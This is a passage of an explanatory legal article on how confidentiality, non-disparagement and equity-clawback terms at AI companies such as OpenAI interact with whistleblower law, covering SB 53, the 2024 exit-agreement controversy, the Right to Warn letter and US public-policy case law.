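# Non-disclosure agreements and safety whistleblowing: when a confidentiality clause binds an employee who reports a risk

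## What these contracts forbid and what makes them enforceable

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract, or a clause in a longer contract, in which a person promises not to reveal specified information. Employers in many industries, including companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, ask their staff to sign one. Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger that one learned of through work. An NDA conflicts with whistleblowing when it covers information that a regulator, a legislator or the public has reason to know, for example that an AI model can help someone build a weapon, or that nobody checked whether it can.

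American law starts from freedom of contract. Competent adults may usually sign away any rights they choose, unless the agreement would violate an important public policy, as the legal research organisation LawAI explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Statutes, court decisions and regulators' rules have created exceptions to that freedom, and Britain and the rest of Europe have their own. How much these exceptions help an employee depends partly on what the employee promised.

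### Four kinds of promise

Most people encounter a confidentiality clause in their hiring paperwork. It forbids them to pass on non-public information they learn on the job, and it usually defines that information at length. The agreement that Elon Musk's company xAI gave a new engineer in February 2024 covers "trade secrets, proprietary technology, inventions, mask works [chip layouts], ideas, processes" and more, according to PPC Land. Such clauses often have exceptions. An opinion from the Michigan Courts (2025) reproduces one that counts students' data as confidential but excludes anything in the public domain through no fault of the employee.

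A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. An employee can break it by making a true statement about a public fact if the statement hurts the company's reputation. In one severance agreement quoted by the National Law Review, employees promised to make no statement to colleagues or the general public "which could disparage or harm the image of Employer". According to LawAI, the terms that OpenAI put to departing staff, which became public in 2024, would have barred them from criticising the company for life, even on the basis of published facts. Some London employees of Google DeepMind also have contracts that bar them from criticising Google after they leave, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

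The severance wording comes from a separation agreement, a contract in which a departing employee gives up legal claims in return for money or for keeping equity. A typical release might read: "In exchange for the payment, the Employee releases the Company from all claims arising out of the employment." Manatt's *NLRB* recounts that the employer in this case, a Michigan hospital called McLaren Macomb, furloughed 11 workers in March 2020 and offered each a different sum for such a release. A release only prevents the employee from suing, but it comes in the same document as clauses that forbid speech, and an employee who refuses to sign loses money. OpenAI went further and threatened vested equity, meaning shares or similar units that the employee had already earned.

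In the hospital's agreement, the employee also "acknowledges that the terms of this Agreement are confidential". Employees could show the terms to a spouse, to a lawyer or tax adviser, or to anyone whom a court or agency "legally compelled" them to tell. A subpoena would satisfy the last exception, but a letter that an employee chose to send to a regulator probably would not. Such a clause also keeps colleagues, reporters and lawmakers from finding out what a company makes people sign. At OpenAI, merely acknowledging that the NDA existed violated it, according to a report by Kelsey Piper of Vox that Futurism quotes.

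### What secrecy legitimately protects

Companies have good reasons to hold people to some of these promises. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An AI company's most valuable trade secrets are its training methods and its model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. LawAI points out that a law protecting every employee disclosure about advanced models would let a company acquire a competitor's weights by hiring someone who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research.

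Confidentiality clauses also protect customers. The students whose records the Michigan clause covers have no agreement with the employee who can read those records, so they depend on that employee's promise of confidentiality.

Disclosing security weaknesses or dangerous technical details raises a different concern, because it can injure people who have no connection with the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires frontier developers (companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations) to publish certain safety documents. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lets them redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The legislature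 also exempted employees' reports under the act from the state's public records law, reasoning that they may contain information that could threaten public safety.

These reasons concern how much detail is disclosed and to whom. A rival or a would-be poisoner might benefit greatly from a test's questions and the model's answers, but would gain little from knowing only that a company skipped the test. The reasons also give little support to a non-disparagement clause when the facts are already public, because that clause protects reputation.

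### What a company must prove

Contract law varies by state and country, but California's model jury instructions illustrate it reasonably well, and most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters there. The company must first show that a contract exists. *CACI No. 302. Contract Formation* (Judicial Council of California, 2025) requires that the terms be clear enough for both sides to understand their duties, that both agree to them, and that each give the other something of value. A promise not to do something can count as value, so an ordinary hiring agreement easily qualifies.

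To recover money, the company must then prove that it did substantially all the significant things the contract required of it, or had an excuse, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 303. Breach of Contract* (2025). It must also prove that the employee did something the contract prohibited and that this breach was a substantial factor in causing the company harm. An employer that never paid the promised severance could fail on its own performance, provided the two sides' obligations depended on each other. Harm is likely to be harder to prove in a safety case. California courts require the causal link between breach and loss to be at least reasonably certain, and a company may struggle to put a figure on what one conversation with a regulator cost it.

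A company can instead ask for an injunction, a court order to stop disclosing information or not to start. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire required an insurance business seeking a pre-trial injunction against a former employee to show that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm money could not repair, and that the balance of hardships favoured it. Federal courts also weigh the public interest, so an employee who has reported a danger can argue that this factor counts against an injunction. In *Duval et al v. DeMaster et al* (2020), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas quoted an earlier ruling that an injunction is proper where an employee has broken a confidentiality agreement or is likely to do so.

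AI companies already use this remedy. In 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, the engineer who had signed its agreement the year before, for allegedly stealing technology. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued an *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*. The case did not concern a safety report, but xAI relied on the same sort of contract that a safety researcher signs.

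### Void, unenforceable and unlawful to impose

A company that can prove every element of its claim may still lose because of the clause's legal status. Lawyers describe that status in three ways, each with different consequences.

A void contract has no legal effect, and the standard example is an agreement to commit a crime. *Void Voidable And Unenforceable Agreements*, an older treatise from Chest of Books, describes an unenforceable contract as valid but blocked by some obstacle, such as a missed deadline for suing. Similarly, courts that side with a whistleblower usually decline to apply the NDA to one report but leave the rest of it in force, so the employee must still keep customers' data private. Some federal agencies have warned that overly broad NDAs are unenforceable where they restrict reports of wrongdoing to the government, according to *Protections For Whistleblowers and Others*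 (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

A clause is unlawful to impose when the employer breaks the law just by offering it to the employee. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees workers' rights to act together, took this view in the Michigan hospital case in 2023. Hunton's *NLRB Rules Severance Agreements with Confidentiality Provisions Violate Employee NLRA Rights* reports that the Board found it illegal merely to offer the agreement if its terms tended to interfere with those rights. SB 53 has both kinds of rule in one sentence. A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents certain employees from making certain safety reports.

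The difference between an unenforceable clause and an illegal one matters most to people who never go to court. A company risks little by leaving an unenforceable clause in its contracts, since at worst it loses a lawsuit it chose to bring, and the clause may still keep employees quiet. If imposing the clause is itself illegal, an authority can act before anyone has tried to speak. LawAI nevertheless suggests that lawmakers might find it less controversial to declare such agreements unenforceable than to prohibit them.

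### Keeping the job and answering the lawsuit

An employee who reports a risk faces two dangers, and protection against one may not cover the other. The employer may retaliate, for example by dismissing or demoting the employee. A whistleblower statute lets the employee sue over retaliation or complain to an agency, and the usual remedies are compensation or reinstatement. The employer may also sue the employee for breach of the NDA. The employee then needs a reason why the court should not enforce the promise, such as the public-policy defence that enforcement would damage an interest the law protects.

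If an employee reports a crime to the authorities under a statute that bans retaliation but does not mention contracts, the employer may not fire the employee for it. But the statute does not settle whether the employer may sue over the NDA, so the employee has to rely on a judge's view of public policy, which is hard to predict. LawAI therefore recommends an anti-waiver provision, a rule that employees cannot sign away their whistleblower rights in a contract.

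Most American employers can dismiss staff without proving that they broke a contract. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that OpenAI fired three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation. OpenAI did not need a court ruling on any NDA to do so. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who said that California law protects people from dismissal when they report internally or to the government, but not when they go to private third parties or the press. On that reading, the researchers could have had a valid defence to a contract claim and still have lost their jobs lawfully. Bullock had no firm opinion on the firings because it was not known what the researchers had shared or with whom.

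### The test engineer

Suppose a test engineer works in California for a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, which SB 53 calls a large frontier developer. The engineer learns that the company released a new model after skipping a dangerous-capability test meant to show whether the model could give expert help in making a biological weapon.

In version A the company has lied about the skipped test. When a large frontier developer releases a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. This company's report describes the test as complete and the result as reassuring. The act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and the managers who approved this one knew it was false. California's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up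 to $1 million.

In version B the company has broken no law. Its report lists only the tests it ran, and no statute required the missing one. The company had not promised that test in its published safety framework either, so skipping it did not violate SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. The model is as dangerous as in version A, but the engineer's legal position is weaker because California's general whistleblower statute covers only reports of legal violations. SB 53 protects some reports of catastrophic risk even where no law has been broken, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* stresses that this protection covers only some employees and certain kinds of very large harm.

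The engineer could take either story to a regulator, a member of Congress or Parliament, an outside evaluator or a journalist. A regulator can keep the report confidential and may have power to act on it. A legislator can ask questions in public. An evaluator, such as the AI-testing organisation METR, may be the best judge of whether the missing test mattered, but legally it is a private third party like any other. A journalist can reach the public, including competitors and people who would misuse the details.

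The engineer must also decide whether to speak from memory or hand over documents. Speaking from memory does not avoid the contract. The hospital's agreement, which McDermott Will & Emery's *NLRB Attacks Confidentiality Clauses in Employee Releases* quotes, covers confidential "information, knowledge or materials", and a clause in those terms would apply to a telephone call as much as to a folder of files. Documents are better evidence, but copying them may break the company's rules on handling data, and a test plan may contain trade secrets that nobody needs to see to understand that the test never took place.

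## How OpenAI tied silence to vested equity

Suppose the test engineer had worked at OpenAI and resigned in early 2024. The engineer would already have promised confidentiality on joining. When the engineer left, OpenAI would also have asked for a promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal the terms of the agreement that banned the criticism. It would have warned that an engineer who refused to sign could lose equity earned over several years. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) made this arrangement public on 17 May 2024, and OpenAI withdrew most of it six days later.

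### The equity terms

OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. In 2024 its employees held units in holding companies named Aestas, and Vox reports that equity often made up most of their expected pay. Employees tended to assume that vested units were theirs for good.

OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) let equity units vest over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest monthly. A member who withdrew, for example after leaving the job, had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company. If the member did not sign, the company cancelled the units, including the vested ones, and the former employee had to return any payments received on them since leaving.

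The company could also cut a member's units to zero after removing that person for cause, or after concluding in good faith that their continued membership would be materially adverse to the company's interests. Vox described this as a power to wipe out the equity of anyone the company fired. The wording is narrower, since it requires one of several listed grounds. Still, a company might well conclude in good faith that a prominent critic was harming its interests.

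Another clause allowed the company to buy out a former employee at any time for "Fair Market Value". According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), this alarmed former staff because, with each grant, they had sent the US tax authority a document giving its fair market value as $0. A grant's value can change over the years, but they asked OpenAI whether they could lose their stock for nothing. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled vested equity or required a repurchase at $0.

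Finally, the agreement let the manager of Aestas, itself an OpenAI company, decide when share sales took place, at what price, how many units people could sell and who could take part.

### What departing employees signed

The exit papers from OpenAI (2024) consisted of a letter and a document headed "General Release". The letter repeated the 60-day rule from the equity terms, but the release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days.

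In return for signing, the employee would "retain all equity Units, if any, vested" by the last day of work. OpenAI offered no severance pay or new shares. The employee gave up many legal claims, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, and also made promises unrelated to past claims.

A non-disparagement clause barred the employee from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. It had no end date and no exception for true statements. A second clause required the employee to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". The employee could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant or close family, but was liable if one of them told anyone else. This clause covered the terms and did not mention the agreement's existence, but that hardly helped, because an employee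 who explained that they could not criticise OpenAI would be revealing a term.

An employee who broke these promises owed OpenAI damages and, if the company won, its legal fees. OpenAI could also recover the equity. Signing therefore removed the immediate threat of clawback, meaning cancellation or recovery of pay or equity already earned, but left the employee's units permanently at risk.

The release contained a savings clause, a statement that an agreement does not prevent certain protected reports. Employees could still file charges with a state or federal agency and give information in its investigations. The test engineer could probably have relied on this clause to report the skipped test to an agency in either version of the story, since it did not require a violation of law. It is less clear whether the clause covered a tip to an agency that had no open investigation. It did not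 mention journalists, outside evaluators or foreign regulators, and a member of Congress is not an agency in the ordinary sense. Employees also gave up any money they might receive from OpenAI through an agency's case, and waivers of this general kind were part of a 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Vox reviewed two cases in which the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week, and an OpenAI representative answered that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

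### Why control over share sales was enough

One departing employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units. The new papers warned that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". In these events, also called tender offers, investors or the company offer to buy a limited amount of stock from existing holders.

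This threat works because holders have no other way to sell. A Google employee can sell vested stock on the market without asking anyone. At OpenAI, the Aestas agreement forbade members to transfer units without the company's consent, so they could not simply find a private buyer. They could sell only in tender offers, and OpenAI chose who took part. An excluded person would still own the units but could not sell them to buy a house or pay a lawyer, and would bear the risk that the company lost value before any stock market listing. OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had not taken anybody's equity.

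A company can also exclude a former employee from share sales more easily than it can cancel their equity. It does not have to sue or announce anything, and a former employee who hears nothing may not know whether a sale took place. CNBC found that OpenAI had held only three sales by June 2024, with nearly two years between the first and second. OpenAI's exit paperwork limited participation to people who complied with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI".

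Even former employees who had signed everything sold on worse terms. In at least two rounds they could sell up to $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million, and they usually sold months later than current staff. If the engineer left with $5 million in vested units, they would need three rounds at that limit to sell them all. OpenAI intended to hold about one round a year, so after the first sale the engineer would depend on the company's goodwill for about two more years.

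OpenAI gave reasons for some of this, but they don't explain why a sale should depend on a promise not to criticise the company. It told staff that separating the groups avoided delays for current employees. Former employees who worked for competitors sold through separate direct deals because the law required OpenAI to share information with everyone in the same tender offer, and that information had covered unfinished negotiations with Microsoft. A spokesperson said that everyone eligible had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI was playing hardball but told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over their shares.

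### Kokotajlo's refusal and the signatures

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI systems that are generally smarter than people. He refused to sign the exit papers, putting at risk equity that TIME puts at about $2 million and that he estimated at 85% or more of his family's net worth.

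Refusing to sign left him free to criticise OpenAI in public, but the confidentiality agreement from his hiring still barred him from revealing what he had learned there in confidence. He probably did not lose the money. Piper first reported that he had surrendered it, but after publication a company spokesperson told her that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. People close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy.

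On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on social media. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said the company had never used it, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

Vox published the documents on 22 May. Kwon had signed a letter telling the employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement of April 2023 three times, once for the OpenAI company that managed Aestas and twice on behalf of its members, under a power of attorney.

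The evidence against Kwon is stronger than the evidence against Altman, because the letter was short and stated the threat openly. Altman's signature shows that he approved a contract that allowed vested units to be cancelled, but it does not prove that he knew how staff used the clause when people left. The clause is on page 51 of a long document, and chief executives sign many things they have not read closely. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether Altman's statement contradicted the documents.

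### The memo of 23 May and who remained bound

In a memo to its former employees on 23 May, OpenAI said that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement", and that it would not enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation clauses (CNBC, 2024). (A non-solicitation clause typically restricts recruiting a former employer's staff or approaching its customers.) OpenAI also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

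Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that "a majority" of past employees had been released. Outsiders could not easily check this, because people still bound by the secrecy clause could not say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements and found only five who had publicly reported a release. It asked former employees who were free to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence more noticeable.

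Piper replied that she was confident the release was widespread. She knew of no one who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, except people with mutual clauses. She said these included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive the email, but in every case she knew of, OpenAI had released them when they asked.

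The releases also varied. In some emails, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, reported in the same discussion that OpenAI had released her from only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. She questioned the email's legal status, since the agreement required both sides to sign any amendment. A former employee who relied on such a written promise would have a good argument against a later lawsuit, though a signed amendment would be safer. Another person noticed that the email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on disclosing that the clause existed, and had to ask OpenAI's permission before mentioning it publicly.

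The May memo did not change OpenAI's control over share sales. In June the company gave up some of that control, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Current and former employees would have the same sales limit, people at competitors could join the ordinary tender offers, and OpenAI would not enforce any clause forcing holders to sell at fair market value. Current staff would still have priority if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

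### The "Right to Warn" letter

The withdrawal removed a ban on criticism but gave nobody permission to reveal confidential information. Barnes thought ordinary confidentiality agreements were a bigger obstacle to safety criticism than the non-disparagement clause, which mattered only for criticism based on public facts.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies addressed this problem in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. Kokotajlo said current OpenAI employees did so because they feared retaliation, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

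The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns about risks with the same bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
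4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The word "hindering" in the first principle is broad enough to cover excluding someone from a share sale as well as cancelling their equity. The second and third principles would have given employees a way to report risks to outside experts, the kind of recipient at issue when OpenAI dismissed three researchers in 2026.

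The fourth principle is the most demanding. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection concentrates on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. In version B of the test engineer's story, for example, the company skipped the test without breaking any law. Under the fourth principle, the engineer could eventually tell the public, even if the fact was confidential. The signatories accepted that people should first try an adequate anonymous process, where one exists, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They did not say who decides whether a process has failed, and an employer and a worried employee would often disagree about that. The principles were also voluntary.

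### Anthropic's terms and later changes

Anthropic faced similar questions, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish answered them on LessWrong in July 2024. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but that it had routinely included such clauses in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had begun removing them in June, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people raising safety concerns. He conceded that some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose the clause. Losing severance pay puts less pressure on an employee to sign than losing equity they have already earned, but a clause signed in exchange for severance can silence a critic just as completely.

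OpenAI continued to treat former staff more equally in its next share sale. Fortune (2024) reported that the December 2024 tender offer, at $210 a share, had looser rules than earlier rounds, which had penalised people who joined competitors. More money was at stake in October 2025, when more than 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, up to $30 million each, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Staff had to hold their stock for two years before selling it.

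The legal structure changed in the same month. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes a plan to convert OpenAI's for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, so the 2023 Aestas terms are a poor guide to what employees hold now. But OpenAI's shares still do not trade publicly. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, then reportedly considered a delay, and CTech describes another tender offer since. In July 2026, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company told Fortune (2026) that he had vested equity he still could not sell.

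Equity now also vests sooner at OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI ended its six-month wait for new staff in December 2025, and xAI had made a similar change that summer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). This is better for employees, but those who leave OpenAI after a few months may now have vested equity to lose, whereas before they had none for the company to threaten. Meta, like Google, is publicly traded, so its employees can sell vested stock on the market.

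### Would the agreement have held up?

No court is known to have ruled on OpenAI's exit agreement. The company withdrew the contested terms within days of their exposure, and the release sent disputes to private arbitration. Barnes wrote that, based on later legal advice, she understood the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. The agreement had at least three weak points.

The first concerns payment. A promise to do what one already has to do does not normally count as something of value, so if the employee already owned the vested units outright, OpenAI gave nothing in return for lifelong silence.

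OpenAI's equity terms supported requiring a release of claims, but gave weaker support for requiring silence. The terms had always made keeping the units conditional on a release, so OpenAI could have argued that nobody owned them outright. However, the Aestas agreement called for a "general release of claims" about matters up to the employee's departure and did not mention criticism. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", but a right to approve its wording is hardly a right to add a new promise about future speech.

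OpenAI might have done better in court by relying on its threat to exclude former employees from share sales. They had no contractual right to join a tender offer, so letting them join would have given them something new. But the papers threatened exclusion without promising a place in a sale to anyone who signed.

Mutual non-disparagement clauses largely avoid the problem, because the company's promise not to disparage the employee has value. The people OpenAI did not release from these clauses in May 2024 may therefore have had the most enforceable agreements.

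Unconscionability is the second weak point. California courts can refuse to enforce a contract that is unfair both in how one side obtained it and in what it contains, and the more unfair it is in one respect, the less unfair it needs to be in the other. The California Supreme Court set out this approach in *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000). An employee would point to the seven-day deadline, the millions of dollars at risk and the surprise of finding a lifelong gag clause in a document described as a release. The promises bound only the employee, who also had to pay half the cost of arbitration.

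OpenAI would have replied that these were well-paid professionals who could hire lawyers, and that the release recorded their chance to do so. A week is short, but some people did use it to get advice. The deadline was a clearer problem for workers aged 40 or over, because federal law requires that they get at least 21 days to consider a release of age discrimination claims, and OpenAI's release covered those claims. The short deadline would have invalidated that part of the release, but not necessarily the promise of silence.

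The third weak point is the forfeiture of earned pay. California's Labor Code forbids employers to demand a release before paying wages that are due, so this objection depends largely on whether vested units are wages. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the state's Supreme Court let an employer keep restricted stock when an employee resigned before it vested, because he had not yet earned it. That reasoning favours someone whose units had vested. But a federal appeals court held in *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999) that stock options were not wages under California law, and OpenAI could have argued that units in a holding company were more like options than salary.

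OpenAI could also have argued that Delaware law applied, since Aestas was formed under it. In January 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court enforced a partnership agreement that withheld money from former Cantor Fitzgerald partners who had gone to work for competitors. The case concerned competition, not speech, but it shows how seriously Delaware judges take a forfeiture that experienced adults have agreed to. An employee in California would have tried hard to keep the dispute under California law, which the release specified.

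An employee who won on any of these points might have escaped only part of the agreement. Under the release, the other terms would survive if a court struck one out, and the confidentiality agreement that employees signed when they joined was a separate contract. An engineer who defeated the non-disparagement clause could have called OpenAI reckless, but would still have needed another legal ground to reveal that the company had skipped the test.

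## When American courts refuse to enforce a promise of silence

Under the public-policy defence, an employee can admit that an NDA was valid and that a disclosure broke it, and still ask the court not to enforce the agreement. Judges developed the defence case by case, so it can help people who are not covered by any whistleblower statute, but it does not stop an employer from dismissing them.

### The balance in section 178

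American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The Restatement is not legislation, but courts often adopt its wording. Under section 178, which is reproduced in the college textbook RVCC's *Legality*, a promise is unenforceable if legislation makes it so. It is also unenforceable if the interest in enforcing it is "clearly outweighed in the circumstances" by a public policy against enforcement.

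The judge weighs the reasons for holding the employee to the promise. LibreTexts' *Bargains Made Illegal by Common Law* lists three: the parties' expectations, what someone would forfeit if the court refused enforcement, and any public interest in enforcement. If a company explained its training methods to an engineer only because the engineer promised secrecy, courts should respect its expectation that the engineer will keep them secret. The company's expectation of silence is much weaker if it wanted the engineer to help hide its own false statements.

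Forfeiture matters most when the company has paid specifically for silence. If it gave a departing employee $100,000 for a non-disparagement clause and a court refuses to enforce the clause, the company loses what it paid for. The company forfeits less under an NDA that an employee signs on joining, because it keeps the benefit of the work the employee has already done. The public interest in enforcement includes the ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as keeping model weights away from thieves.

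Against this, the judge weighs how strong the opposing policy is, whether refusing to enforce the promise would advance it, how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how directly the misconduct relates to the promise. Suppose an engineer's contract contains both an NDA and a promise not to recruit colleagues, and the company lied about a safety test. Enforcing the NDA would hide the lie, but the promise not to recruit has nothing to do with it, so the lie doesn't excuse the engineer for breaking that promise.

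A court that refuses to enforce a promise of silence on public policy grounds must identify a policy that is "well defined and dominant" and that appears in laws and precedents. A judge's own view that disclosure would be good for society is not enough. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court one level below the Supreme Court, applied this requirement in *Fomby-Denson v. Department of the Army* (2001), following earlier Supreme Court decisions. The requirement is the main difficulty for an employee who reports a danger that no law addresses.

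The word "clearly" in section 178 also favours the company, because an employee loses if the two sides are closely matched. In *Newton v. Rumery* (1987), the US Supreme Court left the word out when it stated the principle for promises that give up federal rights, and federal appeals courts have since used the Court's wording. But state law governs most employment contracts, so an employee cannot count on this easier test.

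Police arrested Bernard Rumery, a New Hampshire businessman, for witness tampering after he telephoned the victim in a friend's sexual assault case. The prosecutor dropped the charge, and in return Rumery promised not to sue the town, its officials or the victim. Ten months later he sued anyway. An appeals court held all such agreements invalid because they give prosecutors an incentive to invent charges and hide police misconduct.

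The Supreme Court reversed that decision five to four and enforced the promise. It held that possible problems with some such agreements did not justify striking them all down. Rumery had business experience, his own lawyer had drafted the agreement, and he had thought about it for three days. The prosecutor also had a proper reason for the deal, to spare the victim from testifying.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1987) supplied the fifth vote in *Town of Newton v. Rumery* and wrote separately that officials who rely on such a promise must prove that the person made it voluntarily and that it served the public interest. No other justice joined her opinion, and she was concerned that officials could use the threat of prosecution to get what they wanted. In an ordinary lawsuit over an NDA, the employee who raises the public-policy defence usually has to prove it.

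### Reports to the authorities

Rumery gave up a claim for damages that belonged to him. Four of the justices who ruled against him observed that he had no public duty to sue merely to expose police misconduct. An employee who promises not to talk to investigators gives up something other people depend on, and courts have treated that promise very differently from Rumery's.

*Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Astra USA, Inc.* (First Circuit, 1996) arose from a federal investigation of sexual harassment at a drug company. A former Astra employee told the Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, that she had relevant information but could not disclose it because of her settlement. Astra had made at least eleven settlements in which employees promised not to file charges with the Commission, not to help anyone who did, and not to discuss the incidents. The Commission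 contacted 90 employees and 26 responded, but nobody proved why the others did not.

The court weighed the Commission's ability to investigate against the public interest in settling disputes without a trial. Congress had given the Commission power to investigate, and that power would be of little use if victims and witnesses could not answer its questions. Even a few agreements could block an inquiry, since many victims of widespread discrimination never complain. The court found that letting employees talk to the Commission would hardly affect the interest in settlement, because they would still have given up their own claims and Astra would still have the end to litigation that it had paid for.

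The court therefore held that promises not to communicate with the Commission were void. It explained that an employee's right to communicate with the Commission protects the public, and so is "not a right that an employer can purchase". That reasoning distinguishes the case from Rumery's and suggests that a generous severance payment would not much help a company that sued a former employee for reporting to an agency.

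Astra argued that the Commission could always issue subpoenas. The judges summed this up as a rule that employees "should speak only when spoken to", rejected it, and allowed employees to volunteer information. The Michigan hospital's exception covers only "legally compelled" disclosures, so it would face the same objection if the hospital sued someone who had written to a regulator unprompted.

The First Circuit was reviewing a preliminary injunction, before any trial. It left open whether an employee could validly promise not to file a charge, which it called a close question. The Commission cannot start an investigation without a charge, but employers would be less willing to settle with an employee who could still file one. Many other agencies can investigate on their own initiative, so a tip to one of them looks more like the assistance the court protected.

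Courts are firmest in refusing to enforce a promise of silence when the report concerns a possible crime. In the Federal Circuit's case, the employer, rather than the employee, made the report. The US Army accused Eloise Fomby-Denson, its employee in Germany, of using a forged document to extend her posting. It settled her claims for $85,000, and both sides promised not to disclose the terms. Less than a month later, the Army's lawyers reported the alleged forgery to the German police and told them about the settlement.

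Fomby-Denson argued that the report broke the agreement. The Federal Circuit ruled against her, even assuming that no statute or treaty had required the Army to report. Courts in Texas, Alabama, Michigan and Massachusetts had all refused to enforce promises to conceal crimes or abandon prosecutions, and the judges treated the policy behind those decisions as one of the highest importance. The Army did not have to show that she was guilty. The judges also would not second-guess how much detail the Army had given the police unless there was clear abuse, though courts might not defer to a private employee in the same way.

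The agreement did not mention reports to the police, so the court read it as permitting them. An engineer whose NDA does not mention regulators can ask a court to read it the same way, which may be easier to win than a ruling that the clause violates public policy. The judges did not decide whether their rule would cover conduct that is a crime only in another country, which might matter to an American employee who reports to a European regulator.

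### People whom the secret harms

Sometimes the people being harmed need the information before an authority does. In 1967 the holders of an oil and gas lease in Oklahoma hired Sperry-Sun to survey their well, under a contract that barred the company from telling any third party the results. The survey showed that below about 6,800 feet the well slanted into a neighbouring tract and was taking other people's oil and gas. Sperry-Sun's employees told the neighbours, who sued and won the proceeds. The leaseholders then sued Sperry-Sun for breach of contract.

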